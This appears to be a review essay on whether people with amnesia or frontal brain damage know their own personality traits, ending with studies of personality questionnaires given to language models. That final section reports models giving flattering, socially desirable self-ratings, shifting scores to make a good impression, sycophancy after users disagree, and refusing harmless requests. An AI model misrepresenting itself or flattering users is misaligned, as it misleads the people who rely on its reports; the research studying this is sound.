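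Even if S.G. had truly lost the effect, his missing memories might not be the reason. He may have had damage to the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that is active both when people judge themselves and when they recall their past. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex can also abolish the effect. Healthy people don't seem to need memories of particular episodes to produce it. In *Episodic memory and self-reference via semantic autobiographical memory* (Kalenzaga, Sperduti and colleagues, 2015), 19 younger and 16 older adults thought about past habits, such as playing tennis, and later remembered those cues more vividly than cues for imagined scenes that did not involve them. But these general memories might have brought particular occasions to mind, which would have happened less easily for S.G.

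S.G.'s certainty about his traits averaged 2.50 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.12 for his controls. Stendardi and colleagues see this as further evidence of a weakened self-schema. But M.R. was almost as unsure, averaging 2.56, even though he still remembered his past. The researchers suggest that damage to his insula, a region involved in self-reflection, made him less aware of his traits without harming the schema. S.G.'s uncertainty could also have a cause other than amnesia.

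S.G.'s ratings of his present traits averaged 2.78 out of 4, close to the healthy men's 2.62. This shows only that he used the scale in much the same way, since a man who called himself lazy and punctual would have the same average as one who called himself hard-working and late. S.G. did not repeat his ratings and no informant rated him, so the study tested neither their reliability nor their accuracy. His wife had known him before and after his heart stopped, so her ratings for both periods could have shown whether the self-description he was unsure of was correct, outdated or had never been true.

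## Frontal and hippocampal damage compared

K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus and could still describe his own character, so knowledge of one's traits must depend largely on other parts of the brain. The main candidate is the medial prefrontal cortex, which is active when healthy people judge their own traits. This activity doesn't show that people need the region to make those judgments, because thinking about oneself also brings up feelings and memories, and the region might be responding to those. Researchers have to study patients who have lost the region to find out whether it is needed.

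### What brain scans show

Kelley and colleagues (2002), in *Finding the self?*, scanned people while they judged whether a trait adjective described them, whether it described someone else, or which case it was printed in. One part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded selectively when people judged themselves. Several dozen studies have since used similar methods. D'Argembeau (2013), in *On the Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Self-Processing*, cites two analyses of this research in which the medial prefrontal cortex was the region most consistently active when people judged their own traits. Its lower part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tends to respond more to judgements about oneself, and its upper part more to judgements about other people.

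Not every study finds this preference for the self. In *Involvement of cortical midline structures in the processing of autobiographical information*, Araujo, Kaplan and colleagues (2014) asked 19 people about their traits, such as whether they were honest, and about facts, such as whether they were students. They then answered the same questions about a distant acquaintance. The medial prefrontal cortex was active for both kinds of question and both people. A region further back in the brain was generally more active for the acquaintance. Araujo and colleagues think the activity depends on how much people have to retrieve from memory and how hard they find the decision.

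The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also responds to food, money, friends and possessions. D'Argembeau therefore proposes the valuation hypothesis, that the region registers how much something matters to a person, including her beliefs about herself. In an experiment by his group, people judged their traits in a scanner, then rated how certain they were that they had or lacked each trait and how important this was to them. The two ratings can differ, since a person may be quite sure that she is punctual but not care about it. Activity in part of the ventromedial region rose with importance, while activity in an area higher up rose with certainty.

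### Importance and accuracy

*The Self-Concept Is Represented in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Levorsen, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the medial prefrontal cortex tracks how important a characteristic is to someone or how well it describes them. The researchers asked 28 students to list at least 30 things about themselves, and added items such as *right-handed*, which can describe a person perfectly without mattering to them. Each student rated how important and how accurate the items were, and later judged 40 of them in a scanner.

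For each of the 780 possible pairs of items, the researchers compared how similar the student's ratings were with how similar the brain activity was. If a region tracks importance, two items that matter equally to a student should produce similar patterns there, even if only one of them describes her. The medial prefrontal cortex showed this relationship for importance but not for how well an item described the student, after the researchers allowed for other differences between the items, including how pleasant and familiar they were and how vividly they evoked memories. A second experiment with 35 students gave the same result and showed no corresponding pattern for how important an item was to a friend's identity.

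The details are less consistent. The second experiment linked importance to 280 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, but only 25 of these were among the 306 identified in the first. Total activity in the region did not rise with importance in either experiment, although it had in the study by D'Argembeau's group. In the second experiment, the region was no more active when students judged themselves than when they judged their friends. The experiments support some link with importance, but they do not establish where in the region it lies or what form it takes.

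Even if the link is real, it's unclear what someone would lose if the region were damaged. He might still know that he is stubborn but no longer care. Levorsen and colleagues suggest that people may use a trait's importance to decide whether it describes them. If so, he might also judge his own traits inaccurately.

### Memory for words about oneself after frontal damage

The first group studies of patients tested the self-reference effect, people's better memory for words they have related to themselves. Philippi, Duff and colleagues, in *Medial PFC Damage Abolishes the Self-reference Effect*, found that patients with medial prefrontal damage did not show this advantage. Stendardi, Biscotto and colleagues (2021), in *Present and future self in memory*, then compared seven men in whom a burst aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) had damaged the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with eight patients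 with damage elsewhere in the brain and 23 healthy people.

The task and scoring were the same as S.G.'s, with 18 adjectives for each kind of judgement.

| What the person judged | Frontal patients | Other patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves now | .11 | .25 | .48 |
| The presenter now | .12 | .03 | .27 |
| Themselves in ten years | .06 | .15 | .43 |
| The presenter in ten years | .05 | .08 | .25 |
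| Whether the word was positive | .10 | .18 | .43 |

The frontal patients gained nothing from relating present traits to themselves instead of to the presenter, while the healthy people and the patients with damage elsewhere gained the equivalent of about four words out of 18.

The comparison with patients who had damage elsewhere makes this result easier to interpret than S.G.'s. Those patients also had poor memory and remembered almost nothing about the presenter, yet they still benefited from self-reference, so poor memory doesn't necessarily hide the effect. But the groups were small, and scores varied widely among the patients with damage elsewhere. The self-reference advantage, averaged over present and future, was significantly smaller in the frontal patients than in the other patients (*p* = .04), though the statistical test was fairly lenient. The frontal patients' memory for words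 about themselves was not significantly worse than the other patients' (*p* = .17).

The frontal patients were also less certain of their traits, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.25 for the other patients and 3.05 for the healthy people. They considered their traits less important than the healthy people did, though not significantly less than the other patients. In both comparison groups, people were more likely to recognise a word if they considered the trait important, but importance made no detectable difference for the frontal patients. This gives some support to the valuation hypothesis, because the frontal patients could still say what mattered to them but their memory no longer seemed to reflect it.

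These findings don't establish that the frontal patients were wrong about themselves. A person might know their own character well and still forget which words they had read about it. The patients' average trait ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other groups, but, as with S.G., this doesn't show that they chose the right adjectives.

### Asking the same questions a week later

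*Who am I really?* (Stendardi, Giacometti Giordani and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a task that did not require patients to remember a list. Six patients with ventromedial damage, eight with damage elsewhere and 29 healthy people rated, from 1 to 9, how likely they were to do each of 100 activities, such as walking to work or eating a croissant. They also rated a close friend on the same activities, choosing someone they had never lived with so that the two sets of habits would be less likely to overlap. A week later they repeated all the ratings.

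| Group | Average change in self-ratings | Average change in ratings of friend |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal patients | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Other patients | 0.94 | 1.28 |
| Healthy people | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Both comparison groups gave steadier answers about themselves than about their friends, but the frontal patients did not. They were about as consistent as the other patients when rating a friend and much less consistent when rating themselves, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference. Remembering earlier answers also seems to matter little. D.B., whose amnesia was far more severe, still rated his traits consistently after a week, and the researchers got similar results when they left out the frontal patient with the worst memory.

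The comparison groups changed their answers less when they had been confident of them. The frontal patients showed this relationship when rating their friends but not reliably when rating themselves. Stendardi and colleagues take this as further evidence that the patients' self-knowledge had deteriorated. However, the frontal group's estimates for self and friend (−0.07 and −0.18) have widely overlapping margins of error, so the relationship may have been much the same for both.

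The larger limitation is that the questions were about habits and preferences rather than traits. A person may be unsure how likely he is to read a novel but still be sure whether he is kind. The researchers also had no informant to check the answers, so they measured reliability but not accuracy.

### J.S., who knew his nurse better than himself

*Impaired personal trait knowledge, but spared other-person trait knowledge* (Marquine, Grilli and colleagues, 2016) reports a fuller test of trait self-knowledge in one patient, J.S., who had damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on both sides after an aneurysm. J.S. rated himself on a list of trait adjectives on two occasions, and a nurse who had known him for five years rated him too. J.S. also rated the nurse twice, and the nurse rated himself.

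J.S.'s ratings of himself were much less consistent than those of healthy people and agreed much less with the informant's. His ratings of the nurse were normal in both respects. He evidently understood the adjectives, could use the scale and could form a stable, accurate opinion of someone else's character, but not of his own.

He also favoured flattering words to a normal degree, so he was probably not answering at random. He may have known that he would rather be called honest than cruel but had little idea which flattering adjectives suited him.

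A change in personality could explain part of J.S.'s result. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) describe cases from the 1970s in which people became apathetic, irritable and disinhibited after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex. If J.S. had changed in this way and was describing his former self, he would have disagreed with a nurse who knew him only after the change. But an outdated self-image doesn't explain why his answers changed from one session to the next. K.R. also seemed to describe her former self, yet her answers were very stable.

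Impaired introspective computation might also help explain J.S.'s inconsistent judgments of himself. Juskenaite and colleagues suggested that the medial prefrontal cortex might support this process. If it does, a patient with damage there could get a different answer each time he consulted his inclinations, while still judging his nurse from memory. But J.S. had presumably formed opinions about his own character over many years, so this explanation also requires that he could not retrieve those opinions or did not use them.

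### Patient R, whose opinion of himself was stable

Patient R is the strongest counterexample to the idea that people need the medial prefrontal cortex to know themselves. In 1980, when he was in his twenties, herpes simplex encephalitis destroyed much of the front of his brain and both medial temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. Philippi and colleagues estimate that he lost about 90 per cent of his insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, which borders the medial prefrontal cortex. The disease destroyed the medial prefrontal cortex completely on the right and partly on the left. Some tissue on the left looked intact on one type of scan but abnormal on others.

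R could still think about himself. When the researchers secretly put black eye shadow on his nose, he noticed it in a mirror and wiped it off. He picked himself out of every ordinary photograph that included him, even those taken decades after his illness. In an interview he described himself as a normal person with a bad memory. D'Argembeau cites R as a reason to doubt that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex forms people's ideas of themselves.

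Recognising one's face is a different ability from knowing one's character, so R's personality ratings are more relevant here. He completed the Big Five Inventory twice, a year apart. His item answers correlated at .75 between the two occasions, compared with .71 for 53 healthy people over the same interval. He also rated 270 adjectives and favoured flattering words about as much as seven healthy men of his age did.

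R's opinions of himself were stable, but they differed from his family's. He described himself as introverted, but his mother and sister thought he was more extraverted, and so did the researchers, who had known him for two decades. His relatives also rated him as highly agreeable and not very conscientious, whereas he considered himself average on both. Self-flattery can't easily explain these differences, because he rated himself as less agreeable than his relatives did.

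According to his family, R's view of himself was closer to the reserved man he had been before his illness. Philippi and colleagues attribute this to his amnesia, which limited what he could learn about himself afterwards. Amnesia would also explain why the self-ratings of Garland's seven patients with medial temporal damage were stable and seemed out of date. R had learned that his memory was bad, but not that he had lost his sense of smell. He could not identify a lemon held under his nose while he was blindfolded, but said he could smell it once he could see it.

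Stendardi and colleagues count both J.S. and R as having impaired trait self-knowledge, J.S. because he was inconsistent and R because he was consistent but apparently wrong. This describes the two cases fairly but doesn't explain why similar damage left R, and not J.S., with a stable opinion of himself. If the medial prefrontal cortex were essential for retrieving such opinions, R should have been inconsistent too.

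R's surviving tissue on the left might have been enough, though Philippi and colleagues doubt that it works normally. He also fell ill young, so other parts of his brain had three decades to take over, whereas J.S. was 74 when he was studied. The critical area may also differ from person to person. Levorsen and colleagues suggest such differences as one reason their two experiments found importance in mostly separate places. Two patients are too few to choose between these explanations.

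### How much of a double dissociation there is

K.C. and D.B., who knew their traits but recalled no events from their lives, provide one half of a double dissociation. The other half would be a patient who could recall his life but not judge his own traits. J.S. is the best candidate, because his self-ratings were inconsistent and did not match his informant's.

The dissociation would be complete, however, only if J.S. also recalled his past normally. Marquine and colleagues mainly compared his knowledge of himself with his knowledge of the nurse, which doesn't show whether he did. Normal recall can't be assumed after such damage, because Bertossi and colleagues, cited by Stendardi and colleagues, found that ventromedial prefrontal damage causes a pervasive impairment of episodic memory.

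The evidence for a double dissociation between knowing oneself and knowing someone else is better. D.B. agreed with his daughter about his own character but not about hers, while J.S. agreed with his nurse about the nurse's character but not about his own. The methods were similar. Each man rated himself and the other person twice, and the other person made the same ratings once. Together, the two cases make it hard to argue that the results arose because one task is easier than the other.

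D.B. and J.S. are not perfectly comparable, though. D.B. had known his daughter all her life, so his failure suggests a loss of old knowledge. J.S. had known his nurse for only five years and saw him often, so J.S. could have relied on recent impressions. D.B.'s case also doesn't show that knowledge of other people depends on the hippocampus, because a lack of oxygen can damage many parts of the brain and several other amnesic patients still knew what other people were like.

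The two abilities are even harder to assign to two brain regions. Levorsen and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, only medial prefrontal damage impairs knowledge of one's own traits. But the stroke patient whom Grilli describes had the same impairment after medial temporal damage. Conversely, R kept a stable self-image without most of his medial prefrontal cortex. The location of the damage doesn't reliably predict the self-reference effect either. The frontal patients lacked it and the severely amnesic patient G.A. had it, but S.G., who could not remember his past, seemed to lack it too.

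*Differential contributions of hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex to self-projection* (2015) and *Self-related processing and future thinking* (Verfaellie, Wank and colleagues, 2019) both examine what the two regions each contribute when people imagine events or think about themselves. Such studies can show that the regions do different things, but finding out whether patients are right about their own characters requires a further test.

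In such a test, both groups of patients would rate themselves twice on the same list of adjectives, rate someone familiar, and complete a standard interview about events in their lives. Relatives would need to describe the patient's personality both before and after the damage, because frontal damage can change it. To complete the dissociation, researchers would need to find a frontal patient who recalled his past in normal detail and judged his relative well, but whose ratings of himself were unstable and matched neither of his relative's descriptions.

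## Whether knowing one's traits without remembering is first-person self-knowledge

K.C. and his mother agreed about what he was like after his accident, and she could have told a biographer that he had become reserved. The biographer might later forget the conversation and still know that K.C. was reserved. If K.C. knows it in the same way, he is right about himself but has no special standing on the subject. A sceptic could put this doubt as an argument:

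1. First-person self-knowledge rests on a source that only the person himself has.
2. A patient who recalls none of his experiences has no such source for his traits. He holds a fact about himself that a biographer might hold in the same way.
3. His knowledge of his traits is therefore third-personal.

The sceptic accepts that the patient's ratings may be accurate and objects only to calling them first-person knowledge.

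Psychologists who study amnesia have made claims that support the second step. Klein, German and colleagues (2004), in *A Theory of Autobiographical Memory*, compare knowing a fact about oneself, such as being friendly, to knowing that apples are edible. Klein and Nichols (2012), in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, compare it to knowing that 2 + 2 = 4. They also quote the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought that by remembering a conversation he knew both that it had happened and that he had taken part in it. K.C. has no such memory of any conversation in his life.

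### What healthy people go on

The idea of a private source works best for current beliefs and intentions. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans argues that someone asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war would answer by thinking about the state of the world, not by examining himself. In making up his mind about the war, he would learn what he believes. Richard Moran gives a related account of intentions in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), where a woman can know that she will go to a party because she has decided to go, whereas her husband has to predict it from evidence.

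Neither method works for traits. A woman can't find out whether she is punctual by considering whether punctuality is good, or by deciding to be on time from now on. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop gambling. The gambler knows what he has resolved because he resolved it. To know whether he is weak-willed, he has to look at how his earlier resolutions turned out, just as his wife would.

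Gilbert Ryle concluded in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others, though usually with more evidence. Quassim Cassam defends a narrower version of this view in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014). He distinguishes trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one believes one is wearing socks, from substantial self-knowledge, such as knowing that one is generous. People normally need evidence for substantial self-knowledge. They can easily be wrong, and others can reasonably challenge them.

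If Ryle and Cassam are right, requiring first-person knowledge to have a private source excludes too much. By that standard, even a healthy woman who calls herself stubborn wouldn't have first-person knowledge of her stubbornness, so K.C. would not have lost anything that she has.

The sceptic can answer that some of the healthy woman's evidence is private. She remembers angry replies that she thought of but never made, and her mother never heard them. This is a fair point, but in the experiments by Klein's group and by Grilli and Verfaellie, healthy people didn't seem to rely much on such memories to judge or explain their traits. Unlike K.C., the healthy woman can produce private evidence if asked, but they may well arrive at their first answer in the same way.

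### Knowing something after forgetting the evidence

D.B. had private evidence about himself for most of his 78 years, and may have formed his opinions of himself from it before his heart stopped. He could have lost that evidence and still know what he is like. People have usually forgotten where they learned the general facts they know. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes Sally, who reads in the science pages of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for her. She later forgets where she learned this but still believes it, and Goldman thinks her belief is still justified.

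Goldman also imagines that Sally read about broccoli in an unreliable tabloid. After forgetting the source, she might feel just as sure of what she read, but her belief would still be unjustified. Similarly, one man may think he is considerate because he noticed how he treated people, and another because he likes the idea. Years later neither remembers how he formed the opinion, but only the first man's opinion is justified. If D.B. took his opinions of himself from his daughter, he would know his traits from testimony, as the biographer does.

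D.B. also differs from Sally, who has no reason to think that anything has gone wrong. A patient who understands that he has a brain injury has reason to wonder whether his old opinion of himself still applies, and he can't check it against how he behaved last month. S.G., the painter who lost his memory of his past and was less sure of his traits than healthy men, may have been right to be unsure. Amnesia can therefore weaken a patient's justification for his opinion of himself even if he keeps the opinion and it is true.

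This reply supports the view that the patient knows his traits, but not that he knows them in the first person. The biographer also forgot her evidence, and her knowledge of K.C. is still third-personal.

### "I am stubborn" and "that man is stubborn"

The biographer can know that K.C. is reserved, but she can't know it by thinking "I am reserved". Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, shows that this difference can affect what someone does. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Perry believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and dealt with his own sack only when he realised that he was that shopper.

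An indexical is a word such as *I*, *now* or *this*, whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. John Perry calls *I* essential in this case because replacing it with another term leaves what he did unexplained. The belief that John Perry was making a mess explains why he looked in his own cart only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, the belief that de Gaulle was making a mess would also have made him stop and look in his cart.

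Replacing "I" with a description works no better than replacing it with a name. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, but forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket. His belief that the bearded philosopher was making a mess would then be false, but his belief "I am making a mess" would still be true.

Suppose an amnesic man reads a case file with the name removed. It describes a patient who keeps refusing help and falling over, and he concludes that the patient is stubborn. This gives him no reason to behave differently until he learns that the file is his. Then he can think "I am stubborn", and he may take the nurse's arm. D.B. had first-person thoughts like this when he judged whether each word described *him*. A biographer might know every adjective that fits D.B., but she couldn't conclude from this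 that they fit her.

A patient like D.B. therefore has knowledge that is first-personal in form, but the sceptic's argument is about its source. A first-person thought can come from public evidence. Perry used a trail of sugar, which any shopper could have followed, to work out that he was making a mess, and the man with the file learns from a doctor's notes that he is stubborn. The sceptic may be right that some patients have only public evidence about their traits, but it doesn't follow that they think about themselves in the third person, as a biographer would.

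Philosophers still disagree about whether indexicals are essential. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) argues that the relations people must take into account to act are not, in general, the relations between an indexical and what it refers to. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) explains what he had meant by the term and maintains that some indexicals are essential in that sense. The comparison with the biographer requires only that a man can know that the patient in the file is stubborn without realising that he is that patient.

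### Sensing a trait instead of remembering it

Some patients may also have private evidence about their traits that doesn't involve memory. A man who judges himself by introspective computation relies on his own inclinations, such as an urge to shout at a slow waiter, which neither his daughter nor a biographer can feel. The second step of the sceptic's argument would then be false, because a patient could lose every remembered experience and still have evidence about his traits that nobody else has.

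It would not make his judgment final, though. He infers that he is short-tempered from an urge only he can feel, but the trait also depends on what he does. His family can see whether he shouts at waiters, so they can correct him. Noticing the urge gives him unusually good evidence about his temper, but not the authority that Moran thinks people have over their intentions, because people form an intention by deciding what to do.

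All this depends on whether amnesic patients do judge themselves in this way, which remains a proposal.

### R.B., whose memories did not feel like his own

The case of R.B. is a reason to doubt the sceptic's further assumption that recalling an experience would give a patient first-person knowledge. R.B. was a 43-year-old electronics engineer when a car hit him while he was cycling. Klein and Nichols report that he could afterwards recall scenes from his life at will, such as a childhood trip to the beach and studying with friends in a lounge at MIT. Other people confirmed the events they were able to check.

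But the scenes did not feel like his. R.B. compared the trip to the beach to a photograph of another person's holiday. He was not even upset about having to learn to walk again, because he did not feel that he was the one who used to walk. The feeling of ownership returned one memory at a time, in no obvious order, over about eight months.

R.B. is roughly the reverse of K.C., who had no scenes to recall but knew his own traits. R.B. could tell that the beach scene came from his own childhood only by inferring it from everything else he knew about his life, as a biographer could have done. He seems to have needed no such inference to know his traits. When Klein asked whether he could recall what he was like, before and now, and whether his traits felt like his own, he said yes and added that he had "no identity problem". Klein and Nichols suggest that normal recollection includes a special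 concept of *I*, like the one in Perry's examples, and that R.B.'s older memories lacked it.

The evidence about R.B.'s traits is thin because it comes from one short answer to several questions. Klein and Nichols give no trait ratings by him or by anyone who knew him. He also felt that his memories from after the accident were his own, so he could have judged his present traits from those.

His reports about his memories are open to other interpretations too. R.B. said that recalling the lounge at MIT felt like imagining it. In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache takes this to mean that the scene did not feel like a memory at all. If so, R.B. had not lost a separate feeling of ownership, because a scene has to feel like a memory to feel like a memory of one's own life.

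She adds that the comparison with imagining can't be a full explanation, because remembering and imagining can feel the same. The neurologist Oliver Sacks vividly remembered a wartime bomb falling near his family's house, until his brother told him they had both been away and had only read about it in a letter.

Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, answers with further extracts from the interviews. R.B. said his older memories were like a film about him that he had not made, but that with the newer ones he felt he had been there. Klein concludes that R.B. still experienced the older scenes from a first-person perspective and had lost only the feeling that they were his.

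Klein also argues that if Roache were right, an extraordinary number of imaginings must have turned into memories within months. This misses her point, because she accepts that they were memories all along and says only that they felt like imaginings. The feeling of remembering could have returned to one memory at a time, just as the feeling of ownership could. Klein admits that he and Nichols first described the case somewhat loosely.

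Fernández (2023) proposes in *The ownership of memories* that a memory feels like one's own when one experiences it as matching the past. On this account, the beach scene seemed to belong to someone else because R.B. did not experience it as something that had really happened.

In *The sense of mineness in personal memory*, Trakas (2021) offers a counterexample from her own life. She had a vivid childhood memory of the tango composer Enrique Discépolo dining with her parents. Her parents eventually convinced her that he had died decades before she was born, but the memory still felt like hers until her twenties. She also cites a survey of more than 1,500 students in which over a fifth reported remembering something they no longer believed had happened.

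Trakas also warns against relying on R.B. at all. His condition was temporary, only one research team interviewed him, and he seems to have had little formal testing. The team published only a few fragments of the interviews, which Klein says ran to more than 20 pages of transcript. They also quoted one answer in two ways. In the 2012 version, R.B. says he can relive the scene at MIT, but the 2015 version leaves this out. The difference matters because reliving is central to Tulving's account of episodic memory.

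If R.B.'s reports are roughly right, he had to infer that his memories came from his own life, whether they lacked ownership, the feeling of memory or the feeling of truth. Recalling an experience is therefore not always enough for first-person knowledge of it. The disagreement over which of these he had lost does not affect the reply to the sceptic.

R.B.'s case leaves open whether a person loses something by forgetting his experiences. J.V., a patient Stuss and Guzman described in 1988, had forgotten much of his past and relearned parts of it from conversations and photographs. According to Trakas, he had no feeling of warmth or intimacy towards these events. He knew his past much as a biographer would, and he could tell that something was missing. D.B.'s remarks about his traits don't suggest the same distance, but they were too few to rule it out.

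### Self-knowledge that is out of date

People can't know something that is false. The self-ratings K.R. gave while she had Alzheimer's disease matched her personality before the illness. If she says that she is even-tempered when she has become irritable, she doesn't know that she is even-tempered. Her mistake may resemble another of Perry's examples, in which a professor knows all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but at noon stays in his office until he realises that it starts *now*. K.R. may likewise have kept true information about what she used to be like, and correctly take it to be about herself, without realising that it is out of date.

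She may still know what she used to be like. If someone asked her to describe herself at fifty, she could give the same answers and be right. But she seemed unaware that she had changed since then.

Traits that haven't changed raise a harder problem. Suppose K.R. has always been generous. She correctly calls herself generous, but she would have said so even if the disease had made her mean. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The man's belief is true, but he doesn't know what time it is, because he is right only by luck.

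Comparing healthy adults to that man would be unfair, because their personalities usually change slowly and an opinion that is five years old is still a good guide. The comparison fits better for someone whose brain disease is changing her personality. K.C. does better, since his ratings matched his new personality, and any patient who uses introspective computation should also do better. A high correlation between a patient's ratings and an informant's therefore doesn't establish that the patient knows what he is like now. It also matters whether he would have answered differently if he had changed.

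### The self as known and the self as subject

Some researchers have thought that people who lose their memories of the past lose more than a source of knowledge. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that a person without episodic memory could not represent his past and present states as belonging to the same person. K.C.'s case is hard to reconcile with this claim, because he could at least think of himself as someone who had once been different.

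Klein and Nichols make a weaker claim about D.B., who knew his own traits but was unaware that he had a past. They infer that knowing one's traits is not enough for the sense of identity over time that memory normally gives, but suggest that it may support a different sense of being a continuing self. They mention B., a patient from the 1930s whose awareness reportedly lasted about one second at a time, but who still felt that he was a single, continuing person. His case is weak support because someone who loses every thought within a second could hardly follow a question about how he feels.

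Klein (2012), in *The Self and Its Brain*, argues that much of the confusion comes from using the word "self" for two things. The epistemological self is the self as known, which includes a person's memories, traits and beliefs about himself, together with the brain systems that supply them. The ontological self is the subject who has the experiences. He thinks science can study the first but not the second, because treating the subject as an object of study leaves out what makes it a subject. In 2014, Klein drew a parallel distinction between the evidence that one is still the same person and the feeling that one is.

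The distinction makes the sceptic's conclusion less alarming. K.C.'s traits, like everyone's, belong to the self as known. Even if he knows them only as facts, there must still be a subject who knows them. But the distinction can't show that K.C.'s experience of being a subject is normal, since on Klein's account no test of memory or traits could measure it. It also doesn't explain how K.C. comes to know his traits, which was the sceptic's question.

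The philosopher Carl Craver, who has studied K.C. with psychologists, argues in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves* (2012) against the claim that people with episodic amnesia lack selves. One way to test that claim is to look at what they can still do. In *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel* (2012), Kwan, Craver and colleagues had K.C. choose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. He chose as consistently as healthy people and gave future rewards about as much weight as they did, although he could not imagine how he would use them. Even Klein and colleagues found no obvious problem with D.B.'s ability to reflect on himself or his sense that his thoughts and actions were his own.

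K.C.'s choices are not conclusive, because he could have relied on general knowledge about when a larger reward is worth waiting for. But they show that he had consistent preferences about a future he could not picture. Relatives or doctors who assumed he had no self might stop asking what he wanted, although he could still tell them.

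## Personality questionnaires given to language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts gradually, using a very large amount of text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and act as a helpful assistant. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. It can use the text of the current conversation, but it won't have that text in the next one unless the developer has added software that saves notes and supplies them later.

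A language model resembles a patient with amnesia in one respect. Training changes its weights without storing when or how each change happened, so a model that tends to agree with its users has no record of the training that made it do so. It may reproduce a passage from its training text, but that is more like knowing a poem by heart than remembering the day one learned it. Unlike K.C., who lost the memories of his past, a model never had such memories.

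Researchers have given language models the same personality questionnaires that people fill in. A model's "self-rating" is the answer it produces. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, treat such answers as response tendencies rather than evidence of human-like inner dispositions. We can still ask whether the answers are repeatable and match the model's behavior.

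### Asking again, and asking differently

Models can be extremely consistent when the question stays the same. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a new conversation. The models' scores on five broad traits correlated at .965 or higher across runs. Like D.B., the models could not copy their earlier answers, because no conversation included answers from a previous one.

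Language models' answers to personality questionnaires vary with the order and wording of the questions. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked the questions in 250 different orders, each time in one continuing conversation. They removed the usual randomness from the models' output, so the variation came from the order. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Rewording the questions increased the variation in large models, and having models reason step by step before answering usually increased it too.

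The variation in the models' answers is less serious than it sounds, because healthy people's answers also vary. Single items had a retest correlation of about .65 in healthy people. If the standard deviation between people on an item is one point, each person's own answers would vary by about √(1 − .65), or 0.6 points. But people had two weeks in which their mood or circumstances could change, whereas for the models only the order of the questions had changed.

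*Humanizing LLMs* (2025), a survey of this research, describes a study in which reordering the answer options significantly changed the scores of nearly all models too. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on ordinary rating items about the same tendencies (mean correlation −.07). High reliability on one form of a questionnaire therefore doesn't guarantee similar results on another.

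### Flattering answers and agreeable ones

Models also tend to give socially desirable answers. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a 100-item questionnaire and varied how many items it received at once. When it received 20 items at a time instead of one, its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 out of 5, and its scores on the other four Big Five traits rose. The average shift was 1.2 standard deviations by human norms, enough to move an average person above about 88 per cent of the population.

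Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to cues that the items came from a personality test. GPT-4 could recognise such a test from five items with over 90 per cent accuracy. Telling it that a single item came from a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items. This supports their explanation over the possibility that a flattering first answer led to more flattering answers later in the same conversation.

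Okada and colleagues found that newer models could still distort their scores. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personalities to adopt, and told them either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. On ordinary rating scales, telling the models to make a good impression shifted their answers significantly towards the desirable in all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose between two equally desirable statements about different traits, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant, but the answers matched the assigned personalities somewhat less well. The experiment does not show how much models favour desirable answers without such an instruction.

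Another bias is agreeing with whatever the item states. Someone who agrees that she is talkative should disagree that she is quiet. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models with people on 29 questionnaires. People's scores on oppositely worded items correlated between −.69 and −.82. The models' scores correlated between +.61 and +.81, so models that agreed more with one set also agreed more with its opposite. Response bias accounted for 81 to 90 per cent of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16 per cent in people's. A consistent habit of agreeing could make a questionnaire look reliable even if it measured little of the trait it is named for.

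### Behaviour in place of an informant

A model has no daughter or caregiver to rate it, but researchers can record what it does, which few studies of patients have done. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 models questionnaires about the Big Five and self-regulation and then four kinds of task:

- Risk-taking: deciding how many of 32 cards to turn over when some carry penalties.
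- Social bias: matching names from different social groups with good or bad words.
- Honesty: stating how confident it is in its answers, both at first and on review.
- Sycophancy: answering a moral dilemma, then answering it again after a user has expressed the opposite opinion.

Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

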